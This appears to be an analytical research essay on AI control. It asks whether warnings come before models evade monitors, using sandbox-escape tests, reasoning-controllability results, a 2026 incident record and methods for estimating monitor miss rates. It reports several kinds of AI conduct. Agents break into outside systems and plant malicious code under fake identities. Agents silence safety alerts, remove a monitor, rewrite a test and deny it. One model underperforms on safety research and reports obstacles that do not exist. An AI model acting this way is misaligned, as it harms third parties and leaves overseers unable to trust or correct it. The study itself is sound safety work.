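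Both ways of counting are legitimate. The rate per attempt measures how often a model that tries to escape evades the monitor, and it at least roughly tripled. The rate per run measures how often an instruction to escape leads to an unnoticed escape, and a developer can lower it by training the model to refuse. However, a model that refuses a tester's instruction to escape might still try when escaping would serve some purpose of its own. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off.

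The success rate per attempt is p in the model of repeated attempts described earlier, where the chance of catching a failed attempt before one succeeds is at most 1 − p. That limit was above 85% for the earlier AI models, but it is 55% for Mythos 5.2 and 68% for DERWENT. These figures assume a monitor that recognises every failure, and a real one will do worse.

It is also unclear when this window opened. A rate below 15% may still be above zero, and if one of the earlier models escaped unnoticed even once, the first success came before anyone had seen a worrying trend. By that strict standard, there may never have been a window for the weakest sandbox.

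The results are more encouraging in the hardest cases, where getting out required the most complex actions. The monitor caught almost all of those attempts, 凤凰网科技 reports. This suggests a better way to measure lead time, which is to rank the cases by difficulty and track how long models take to progress from evading the monitor at one level to evading it at the next. Evasion at each level then gives warning of evasion at the level above. AISI's results show models evading the monitor in the easiest cases but rarely in the hardest. Testing a few more generations of models would show how fast they progress.

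### Why models became harder to monitor

How long developers take to respond depends partly on why models are becoming harder to monitor. If something in the training is responsible, they might undo it in the next training run. If greater ability by itself is responsible, every new generation will be harder to monitor, and developers can only look for other kinds of oversight.

OpenAI attributes the decline to greater ability, and Tomek Korbak, one of the researchers behind the March study, cited a jump in intelligence. This is plausible, since a more capable model needs fewer written steps and is probably better at following all instructions, including those about its reasoning. Google DeepMind has acknowledged a decline too, saying that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than the version before it.

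Ability may not explain everything. The March study found that more reinforcement learning reduced a model's control over its reasoning, whereas Astra's control increased during training. The jump from 6 to 40 minutes is also much larger than earlier models would have led us to expect. The steps in controllability were similar in size on the odds scale, so if something other than ability raised that score, it may have started with Sol.

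In 2025, OpenAI named the obvious possible causes when it said that readable reasoning might be fragile to changes in training methods, data and scale. One is the model's design. Astra makes some use of recurrent depth, which runs information through the same internal layers repeatedly so that the model can do more work before it writes anything. OpenAI says that Astra uses only a little of this and that it isn't the cause. Another possible cause is the training data, which now includes a good deal of public discussion about AI companies reading their models' reasoning. A model could learn from this that its reasoning is read, though nobody has shown that Astra did.

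The third possible cause is training that grades the reasoning itself. Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good may teach it to write reasoning that looks good. OpenAI tries to avoid this but found that it had accidentally done it with several earlier models, not including GPT-5.5. It found no clear loss of monitorability in those models. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the accident would otherwise have raised. That is a fairly good result for those models, but it doesn't explain why the scores rose so steeply after GPT-5.5.

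### Ability is not inclination

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that were following instructions, so it doesn't show what they would do unprompted. OpenAI acknowledges this limitation in its own test and says it would ideally study models that already have bad aims and see whether they can hide them.

We can partly check this because AISI has tested several of the same models for misconduct that nobody requested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cybersecurity tests in which five models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thought the details of training had a large influence.

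A second set of tests gave a very different result. AISI placed models in simulated networks to see whether they would attack targets outside their assignment. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports how often the models completed an attack on a simulated outside software project without being told to.

| Measure | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters its reasoning when told to | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
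| Attempts to cheat, unprompted | 11.4% | 12.6% | – |
| Completes an out-of-scope attack, unprompted | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, controllability rose more than ninefold while attempts to cheat hardly changed. This is good evidence for the objection, although AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because the program that looked for cheating may have missed some. The attacks are harder to interpret because a model needs both willingness and skill to complete one. The rise from 0% to 29.2% could reflect an increase in either, and AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5. When the researchers told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the rate fell substantially, which makes at least some of the attacks look more like overreach than a settled aim. Astra also often acknowledged the task's scope in its reasoning before exceeding it, so in those cases it wasn't using its new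 control to hide that it was doing so.

OpenAI reports, however, that Astra produced about half as many of the more serious misconduct flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Monitors raise these flags, so a model that is harder to monitor will also produce fewer of them. But OpenAI's production monitors cover actions as well as reasoning, so at least part of the drop probably reflects better behaviour.

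One case is hard to classify as a matter of either ability or inclination. OpenAI's researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the test that followed. Astra met about 16% of the hidden marking criteria on tasks presented as AI capabilities work, and about 10% on matching tasks presented as safety research. In most of the original sessions, Astra's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misconduct. Sol hadn't behaved this way.

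OpenAI has no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. Williams suggested that the model judged the tasks dubious and underperformed instead of refusing openly. If so, this isn't strategic deception in Shi and colleagues' sense, but the false reports still misled people, and nobody had told the model to make them. The objection from inclination is therefore a good reason not to treat 60.9% as a rate of deception, but a weaker reason to think that models won't use the ability.

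### Monitors improve too

Measuring models requires a fixed monitor, but a sensible developer would update its monitor over time. In 2025, one AISI team tried to make a Claude model do harmful side tasks unnoticed, while another improved the monitors over three rounds. At a 1% false alarm rate, the first version missed 67% of the harmful cases and the last missed 6%. The monitors used an older and weaker model than the one they were watching, so oversight doesn't always require an equally capable model.

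However, a new model arrives before its monitor has caught up. The Oxford and SaferAI researchers point out that until someone updates the monitor's rules, it judges the new model by the standards of the old one. A fixed-monitor test therefore underestimates what overseers could do after a few months of work, but is about right for the first day. To see whether oversight is keeping pace, researchers would need to report two results for each new model, one against the old monitor and one against the best monitor then in use. If the first gets worse while the second holds steady, developers are keeping up.

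### Lead times against response times

The tests give at most about three months' warning for control over reasoning, and none for problems solved without reasoning. R, the time from a warning to a working remedy, varies greatly with the remedy.

| Response | Time |
|---|---|
| Review an internal coding session at OpenAI | About 30 minutes after it ends |
| Contain the agent in AISI's July incident | About an hour after the alert |
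| Extend existing safeguards to a new model at OpenAI | Less than two months |
| Publish a full assessment of the July incident | Almost three months |
| Reverse the loss of monitorability | No success reported by GPT-6.2 Astra |

The 30-minute figure comes from Help Net Security, which also reports that OpenAI reviews about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic this way. After 30 minutes, someone may already have accepted the code.

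OpenAI's response to the July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows how quickly a developer can act when it already has the tools. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. By the time it released Astra in early September, it had trained the model to refuse harmful cybersecurity requests more reliably and had added monitoring that can stop suspicious activity. It also extended its monitoring for misconduct to all outside use of Astra that involves tools, which takes considerable computing power.

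That is an R of under two months, which would fit in a three-month window. But the new monitoring resembled a system OpenAI was already running internally, and the company believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in if they had been in place. OpenAI had to apply a known remedy more widely, which is much easier than inventing one.

Understanding an unfamiliar failure takes longer. AISI noticed the Mythos 5 incident on 28 July, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October, alongside an independent report. Anthropic's assessment found that the model had taken unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The investigation took almost as long as the interval between Sol and Astra, and it produced a diagnosis, but the remedy is still in dispute. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's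 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models recognised that they were in a test. R has an end date if training explains the improvement, but if the models recognised the test, the developer has yet to fix anything.

The same doubt applies to the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to leave the sandbox. The refusals could be evidence of a successful fix, and developers want models to refuse such instructions. But when the model did try to leave, its success rate was the highest AISI had recorded in that test, so a fix of this kind works only if the model refuses.

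No remedy for the loss of monitorability is in sight. In September OpenAI said it was looking for ways to reverse the rise in controllability in later training runs, and for monitors that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. It warned that if monitorability fell as much in later generations as it had with Astra, it would soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misconduct. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, reports that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests, although monitors that also had access to its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. The release schedule allowed only one release cycle to work on the problem, which is little time for research.

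### What would confirm or refute a usable window

A convincing confirmation would require developers to publish thresholds in advance for both the warning and the failure. The warning would have to come at least one full generation before models beat the monitors then in use, and the gap would have to be longer than developers had actually taken to respond to similar problems. This pattern would have to hold across several generations and more than one company. Models would also climb AISI's ladder of sandbox cases one rung at a time. The most persuasive evidence would be a remedy that left a later, more capable model worse at evasion than the one that prompted the warning.

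A series of models in which the warning and the successful evasion kept arriving together would refute a usable window. So would leads that were regularly shorter than R, or models that went from the lowest rung of the ladder to the highest in one generation.

Astra fits the refuting pattern for monitors that read only reasoning, but it is a single model. If nine windows in ten were usable, there would still be a 10% chance of missing any given one, and a 1% chance of two independent misses. Astra's control over its reasoning and its ability to work without it don't count as two independent misses, because they appeared in the same model, quite possibly for the same reason, and both weaken the same kind of monitor.

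Developers have had a warning about monitors that also see actions, and the result there is still open. Astra and Mythos 5.2 showed that simple misconduct can get past some monitors, but the most complex attempts in AISI's sandboxes almost always fail. If the next two generations of models still fail at the most complex attempts, and OpenAI or another developer brings controllability back down to Sol's level in that time, that would be the first good laboratory example of a developer using a window before it closed.

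## Do catches in real use come before undetected successes?

Researchers can use laboratory tests to find when a model becomes able to beat a monitor on request, but only a record of real incidents can show whether anyone notices when models deceive people without being asked to. Such a record began to form in 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and others published accounts of AI agents exceeding the limits people had set for them.

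### The pattern a window would leave

If a window exists for a serious kind of deception, the first case overseers discover should be an attempt they catch in progress. When they later search old records with better tools and more time, they should find no earlier success of that kind and no hidden act worse than the ones they caught live.

Suppose a company catches an agent in May falsifying a log to hide that it deleted customers' data. In December, the company searches the whole year's records. If it finds forty cases in which agents lied about skipping a minor check, the window for hidden deletions is still intact, but the one for minor lies isn't. If it finds that another agent hid a deletion in February and nobody noticed, the first success came three months before the first catch, so the May catch came too late to be a warning.

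Only acts that involve concealment can confirm or break this pattern. If an agent breaks into a server without hiding its tracks and nobody looks at them for months, we learn that the detection lag (the time between an act and when the people responsible learn of it) is long. Even if the break-in does great harm, it doesn't show whether clumsy lies come before good ones.

### The incidents

The table lists the incidents roughly in the order they happened, which is very different from the order in which people learned of them. A dash means that none of the accounts named in this section gives the detail.

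| Incident | Setting | Date of act | Date noticed | Who noticed | Concealment | Stopped in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | Test | January | August | Anthropic, in old records | None found | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | Test | April or later | Late July | Anthropic, in old records | None found | No |
| Anthropic research model breaks into outside accounts | Test | April or later | Late July | Anthropic, in old records | None found | No, though it broke off by itself |
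| Claude Mythos 5 publishes a malicious software package | Test | April or later | Late July | Anthropic, in old records | None found, but disputable | No |
| Google's Gemini case | – | May | – | – | – | – |
| OpenAI's Medicare portal case | – | 18 June | August | – | – | – |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | Test | 11–13 July | By 16 July; by OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | No deception of people | No |
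| Claude Mythos 5 tries to plant code in a public project | Test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Members of the public; AISI's security team | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol agent silences safety alerts | Working use | 3 October | By 20 October | – | Yes, by omission | No |
| GPT-6 Astra agent removes a monitor | Working use | 6 October | By 20 October | – | Yes, a false denial | No |

The earliest of the three cases that Anthropic disclosed in July dates from April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Medicare case shows a lag of at least six weeks. It belongs with the incidents on US government websites that OpenAI reported about its own agents, which are mentioned in Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*. The Gemini case can't support either side without more detail. The table is probably incomplete too, since the Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos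 5 kept targeting real people* names Google, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed rogue behaviour by their agents.

Most of what we know comes from tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's tests, like AISI's, deliberately ran without Claude's safeguards against cyberattacks. The public never gets the models without them, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a customer's agent would do such things. However, the tests do reflect real use for developers and testing firms, who work under exactly those conditions, as the security news site The Hacker News points out.

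### Few of the cases were deceptions

According to The Record, AISI told reporters that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's earlier incidents involved deceiving people, and that the cases of AI deception METR had previously documented targeted automated graders. Semafor also saw no obvious attempt to fool humans in the earlier break-ins. With one possible exception, the January case, the July disclosures and the Hugging Face attack therefore count as evidence about detection lag.

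AISI's incident is the clearest deception in the table. The Hacker News reports that the Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get its code accepted. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second invented identity to vouch for the first.

This ambitious deception failed in public, which seems to fit what people who believe in a window would expect, but only part of it was clumsy. The agent picked its targets because of a coincidence of names, and neither they nor their software had anything to do with the test. The Hacker News judged the plan wrong at every step but the execution competent. An agent that lied this well in support of a sensible plan might have been harder to stop.

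The agent may also have thought that the people it was lying to were characters in the test, in which case "deception of real people" would overstate what it was trying to do. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at AISI tested this explanation by editing the summary of its progress that the agent was working from. They added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, then let the model continue in a simulation. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples.

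So a mistaken belief explains little of the behaviour, at least in the simulation. The same researchers found a gap between answers and actions in Mythos 5 and in most of the other models they tested.

The possible exception among the earlier cases is the software package that Mythos 5 published during one of Anthropic's tests, while writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from that session separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model's reasoning had clearly said the system was real in response to only about 1% of them. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer, 27% of the time compared with 13%. Anthropic doesn't consider this a large effect, and it found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning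 was misleading.

Whether a success or a failure came first could depend on whether the model's talk of a simulation was a lie or a mistake. The package reached 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database, before anyone at Anthropic knew. If the model was lying, a deceptive agent had achieved much of what it was after before AISI's case came to light on 28 July. If it was mistaken, the first serious deception in the table is one that failed. Even a lie might have made little difference at the time, because Anthropic only later built the monitors that this reasoning would have fooled.

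### What Anthropic found when it looked back

Incidents are also found by later searches, and Anthropic has made the largest one so far. After OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic checked whether Claude had ever got out of a test in a similar way. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, all in environments built by Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers.

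Anthropic had used an AI agent to speed up the search, but it missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling records for METR to examine. It contained the January case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million transcripts. The set included all the records of the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, many tests unrelated to hacking, training environments, and the logs of subagents (helpers to which an agent hands part of its work). A first pass selected 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, which span seven runs, and no others of similar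 or greater severity.

This is quite good evidence that Anthropic had no fifth break-in of that size in those records. Finding the four known cases again was a useful check on the method, but four cases are too few to show that it would find nearly all such incidents.

The result is much weaker evidence about deception. The first pass looked for internet access, so the transcript of an agent that lied about its work in a sealed environment could easily have been among the 98% that nobody reviewed further. The records that Anthropic lists come mainly from testing and training, so they don't establish what happens when customers use Claude. The reviewer was also an AI model, like the monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled. The reviewer wasn't fooled in that case, but a persuasive record that nobody yet knows about would be a harder test.

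These searches count against the window for unauthorised action, where the pattern failed, but not for concealed action, where it has held so far. Anthropic caught none of its four incidents while they were happening, and it says they were more severe than any behaviour it had previously described in its system cards. The later search therefore found worse unauthorised action than the live catches had. Anthropic found no concealment in any of the four, but its assessment of the January case is preliminary, and METR is to investigate it with the others.

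By August, AISI had also searched about 40,000 old transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. These transcripts matter more for the order of catches and successes than their number suggests, because AISI's tests have already produced one serious deception. If an earlier deception succeeded, the first success would have come before the July catch.

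### Deception during ordinary work

The two October cases are closer to what most people mean by real use. OpenAI's staff were using coding agents for routine jobs, and nobody had asked the agents to attack anything or switched off their safeguards for a test. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) dates the acts to 3 and 6 October and OpenAI's report to 20 October.

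In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to turn employees' feedback on Slack, a workplace chat service, into test tasks. The agent was not allowed to post anything there while it searched. When the monitor in the new software stalled, the agent had to decide whether this rule also covered automatic safety alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* reports that the agent first decided, correctly, that it did not. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing the alerts. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the subagent to suppress them. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them.

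The agent told the researcher only that it had sent no messages, which was true but left out what the researcher most needed to know. Few of the benchmarks in Shi and colleagues' survey test for omissions, so developers have had little practice at catching them.

In the second case, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra was copying part of one program into another. Although a different agent had told it never to disable the monitor, it passed the job to a subagent with a weaker instruction, to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the program they were copying from. That program had no monitor, and both agents took this as permission to remove the one in the user's code. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. Astra reported the job as finished and mentioned none of this. When the user asked whether it had removed a monitor that was switched on, Astra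 said no.

OpenAI hasn't established why the agents acted this way. It is considering whether they failed to understand why monitoring matters or have a particular tendency to evade it. It plans to investigate by running paired tests, replaying the decisions and examining the models' internal activity. The instruction weakened as it passed from one agent to another, so carelessness could plausibly explain the removal, but it doesn't explain the denial. The denial was deceptive in effect if the user believed it, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it was strategic.

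Whether OpenAI caught these deceptions before they succeeded depends on when someone noticed them, and Help Net Security's account doesn't give that date. OpenAI must have known by 20 October, so the lags were at most 17 and 14 days. Neither run stopped automatically. The Sol agent's goal was to complete its job without sending alerts, and it seems to have met that goal, so its omission looks like a small, successful deception. Astra's denial may have failed sooner, because the user was already asking the right question.

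Reports also differ on how serious the cases were. Business Today's *OpenAI's AI agents disabled safeguards meant to monitor them* says that OpenAI classified the incident as highly critical. Help Net Security and the Mexican news outlet Entrelíneas, in *Dos agentes de inteligencia artificial de OpenAI*, report that neither case received the top rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately. The cases affected no outside parties.

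Besides these two cases, Help Net Security reports, OpenAI had seen several others in which an agent launched new software with monitoring switched off. The company was still monitoring the agent, but not the software it had launched, which leaves a serious gap in live detection. OpenAI has since told its automatic reviewer of coding work to block attempts to disable monitoring, and it plans to shut down workloads that lack proof of adequate monitoring.

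Evidence from real use is somewhat more encouraging. OpenAI's monitor for internal coding covered tens of millions of sessions in its first five months, according to Entrelíneas. About a thousand raised moderate alerts that needed human review, and none reached the highest level. People can read a thousand alerts in five months, so OpenAI's overseers were at least in a position to catch misconduct promptly. The numbers don't show how much the monitor missed.

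Anthropic had a similar experience with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It introduced a 24-hour review before staff could use the model widely as an agent, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. OpenAI, as thezvi describes, temporarily took an internal model offline because of problems severe enough to need new safeguards. Developers at both companies have learned of problems by watching models at work.

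One early catch did involve concealment. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, describes an early version that accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to use. The model submitted a leaked answer and adjusted its stated uncertainty to look less suspicious. Anthropic found internal activity associated with avoiding suspicion, and didn't see the behaviour in the final version. In this small case, the developer caught a crude deception and may have fixed its cause, as a usable window would allow.

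### Who noticed, and how long it took

Developers depended heavily on other people. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI confirmed that its models were responsible. OpenAI later conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response. In AISI's test, members of the public had challenged the malicious code while the agent was still running and able to argue with them. Traffic through an anonymity network, rather than a lie, set off AISI's own alarm.

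Over about six weeks, Hugging Face's disclosure led to OpenAI's, OpenAI's led Anthropic to search its records, and preparing those records for METR led to the discovery of the January case. The cluster of disclosures in July and August therefore mostly reflects when people began to look, and is a poor guide to when agents began to misbehave.

Outsiders are good at noticing harm to themselves. Hugging Face could find an intruder in its systems, and the maintainer could read the code he was asked to accept. But if an agent quietly does poor work on safety research, or gives its developer a false account of a test, there is no outside victim to report it. Catches by outsiders in real use are therefore weak evidence that developers would catch deception aimed at developers, the kind that could disable oversight.

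Users can fill part of the gap. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses a reasoning model to study users' responses for signs that another model has done something wrong. This could reveal kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to test for. The method will work best when users notice a problem, as the programmer in Astra's case did, and worst when a deception leaves them satisfied.

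Outside testers also need access to the models. AISI found the most deceptive case of the year, but eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic didn't give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before release. If the organisations most likely to find a problem can test fewer models, recorded catches could fall even if the models behave no better.

The detection lag seems to have shrunk over the year. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January case and at least twelve weeks to find one from April. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack, and AISI three days. The October cases came to light within 17 days. Some of this improvement is probably real, since the companies have added monitoring and know better what to look for. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour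 in AISI's test immediately.

But the figures would look like this even if overseers had become no faster. Suppose agents do one bad thing a week throughout the year, and overseers always find half of these acts within days and the other half after seven months. At the end of October, they know about all the acts from January to March, but only the quickly found half of those from April onwards. The average known lag therefore drops from about three and a half months for the earlier acts to a few days for the later ones. The October acts in the table can't yet have a lag of seven months, so it is too early to say that long lags have stopped.

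### What future records could show

A fairer measure would track all the known acts from a given quarter for at least a year and report what share the developer discovered within, say, 30 days. Acts discovered later would lower the score for the quarter in which they took place. So far, the first quarter of 2026 has one known break-in from the table, and Anthropic took far longer than 30 days to find it. If the last quarter of 2026 still scores well at the end of 2027, after thorough searches, then detection has really improved.

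Confirming a window for serious deception would require developers' own monitors to catch the worst concealed acts of each new generation of models in progress, and later searches of the same period with better tools to find only less serious ones. The record would be more convincing if it included deceptions with no outside victim, and if the pattern held across several companies that searched equally hard. One quiet year at one company would be consistent with a window, but also with honest models or poor searches.

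A single case can refute a window. If a company found that an agent had hidden an act of sabotage a year before anyone caught an attempt at the same thing, it would have had no window for that kind of deception, though it might still have one for other kinds. The general expectation that clumsy failures come first would be in doubt if reviews of old records kept finding successful deceptions more serious than anything caught live. This would be particularly true if they happened where monitoring was weakest, because systems that were waiting until they expected to succeed would act there.

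The record so far contains one serious deception that people clearly stopped, a few small ones in real use with uncertain dates, and an ambiguous case that may have been an earlier success. This is compatible with a usable window, but two or three cases can't establish whether catches come before successes. If developers took months to discover agents that broke in openly, we shouldn't assume they would have found a capable agent that was hiding its actions.

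New reporting rules could make later records more useful, but only if they require the right facts. In October, three US agencies published voluntary practices for handling AI agent incidents. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* reports that these are incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. That definition covers both open and concealed acts, so a count of incidents alone couldn't test for a window. Each report would also have to state whether the system hid anything, when it acted, and when and how someone found out. A bill in the US Senate would give the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers 72 hours to report security incidents that pose an acute risk to national security. Companies can't report what they haven't noticed, so such a deadline wouldn't have shortened the seven months in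 which Anthropic didn't know of its January case.

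## What can caught cases tell us about missed ones?

Developers can count the deceptions they catch, but the window closes with one they miss. A simple identity connects the two. If agents attempt deception A times in some period, and overseers promptly detect each attempt with probability q, the expected number of catches, C, is:

C = A × q

(Unlike d, which was the chance of recognising a failed attempt, q also covers successful ones.) Catches can fall because agents attempt fewer deceptions or because overseers miss a larger share of them. Either could explain why a company catches 160 false reports in the first half of a year and 80 in the second.

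| Period | Attempts | Chance of detection | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 200 | 80% | 160 | 40 |
| Second half, if agents deceive less | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Second half, if agents deceive better | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |

The company sees only the false reports it catches, and it catches 80 in both cases. But the number it misses has halved in one case and tripled in the other.

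OpenAI faces this ambiguity with GPT-6 Astra, which drew about half as many serious misconduct flags as GPT-5.6 Sol but was harder to monitor. If the monitors were half as likely to detect Astra's misconduct as Sol's, the two models misbehaved about equally often. If they were three-quarters as likely, Astra misbehaved about a third less. In a later addition to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

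A steady count is ambiguous too. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and thezvi took this as a sign of losing ground because he expects such tests to become more misleading with each model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misconduct flags during reinforcement learning, partly to decide whether the company should change what it is doing. If the flags become rarer, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may have learned to avoid setting them off.

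To interpret a count of caught cases, we need an estimate of q, the fraction of cases that are caught, and it has to be most precise when q is low. With 80 catches, lowering q from 90% to 80% raises the number of misses from about 9 to 20, while lowering it from 20% to 10% raises the number from 320 to 720.

### Planted test cases

A developer can estimate q by planting known examples of misconduct among ordinary records and counting how many the monitor catches. Suppose it plants 1,000 and the monitor catches all of them. If the true miss rate were 0.3%, the chance of this result would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%, and a higher miss rate would make it even less likely. The developer can therefore put the miss rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after no misses is 3 divided by the number of planted examples.

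The cases have to be independent, though. If the developer made all 1,000 by rewording ten examples, it may have tested little more than ten, and a clean result on ten cases only puts the miss rate below about 26%.

The test also has to include the people who read the alerts. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a process in which AI monitors flag suspicious activity, then human reviewers judge whether it is concerning. If a monitor flags 95% of planted cases and the reviewers dismiss a fifth of those as harmless, q is 76%.

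Even a well-run test measures the miss rate only for cases like the planted ones. Suppose one in ten real deceptions is of an unfamiliar kind that the monitor misses 80% of the time. The overall miss rate is then about 8%, more than 25 times the limit the developer calculated. Planting another 9,000 familiar cases could lower the calculated limit to 0.03%, but the monitor would still miss about 8% of real deceptions.

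The choice of test cases makes a large difference to a monitor's measured miss rate. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Davies, 2026) reports that a monitor OpenAI had previously used in production missed between 0.5% and 20.8% of cases, depending on how much optimisation went into them. Artificial cases may also contain traces of how researchers made them, which can affect the monitor's verdict. Davies argues that anyone who treats such test results as evidence about real use must separately justify the choice of cases, and considers how to do so convincingly an open problem.

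Real cases avoid some of this artificiality, but they have their own bias. To estimate how often its monitor missed cheating, AISI ran it on examples that people had identified by hand. This is a sensible check, but the examples couldn't include any cheating subtle enough to get past those people.

### Why trustworthy examples are scarce

Ideally, a developer would plant real examples of strategic deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, by Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind (2025), argues that researchers lack such examples because they can't label them with confidence. The paper compares the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may be trying to change what its owner believes, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining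 when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely.

Language models are at least as hard to interpret. Researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but the model is probably reacting to the name, not trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. Other researchers get models to deceive by giving them a fictional scenario, which a model may treat as role-play. A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true, so a statement that contradicts what the model said elsewhere may look like a lie but be honest.

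Results from a test set that mixes reflexes with strategic lies are hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues point out that a detector could flag every strategic lie and none of the reflexes, and so score badly on the test even though it works well on the cases that matter. Researchers can partly separate the two by changing what the model believes and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly, but each example takes careful work.

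Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find them useful but insufficient alone. One is to label examples by reading the model's chain of thought. They considered this sound for 2025 models, but it is less reliable for Astra, which can often alter its reasoning on request. Another is to collect deceptions from real use, but this is somewhat circular for estimating misses, because the collection contains only deceptions that somebody noticed.

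A monitor can sometimes catch a false claim without determining what the model intended. If an agent reports that it ran a test and the log shows that it didn't, the monitor can flag the mismatch whether the agent lied or made a mistake. The labelling problem is therefore worse for detectors that look for deceptive intent, for instance in a model's internal activity, than for monitors that compare claims with records.

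But intent still matters, because a strategic deceiver chooses when and where to act. Suppose a company's monitors detect 90% of misconduct in one half of its systems and 20% in the other. If agents make 100 attempts in each half, the monitors catch 110 of the 200. If the agents then make all 200 attempts in the weaker half, the monitors catch only 40. Planted cases spread evenly across both halves would give a q of 55% both times, so the company would conclude that its agents had become much more honest. It would do better to report a separate miss rate for each part of its systems and focus on the highest.

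### Searching the same records twice

Planted cases test a monitor on deceptions that someone already knows about. To estimate how many unknown ones remain, a developer can search the same records twice, using different methods, and see how far the results overlap. Suppose one search finds 40 deceptions and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The second search found 24 of the first search's 40, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the deceptions in the records, its 30 finds are 60% of the total, which must be 50. In general:

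N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases each search found, m is the number of cases both found, and N is the estimated total. Together the searches found 46 different cases (40 + 30 − 24), so both missed about four. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They mark the fish from one catch, put them back, and count how many fish in the next catch are marked.

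If the records also contain 20 deceptions that neither search can detect, the total is 70 and the searches have missed 24. Neither search finds anything new, so n₁, n₂ and m don't change, and the estimate is still 50. The developer thinks it has found 92% of the deceptions when it has found only 66%. A capable deceiver would try to make its deceptions undetectable by both searches, and the formula can't show whether any such deceptions exist.

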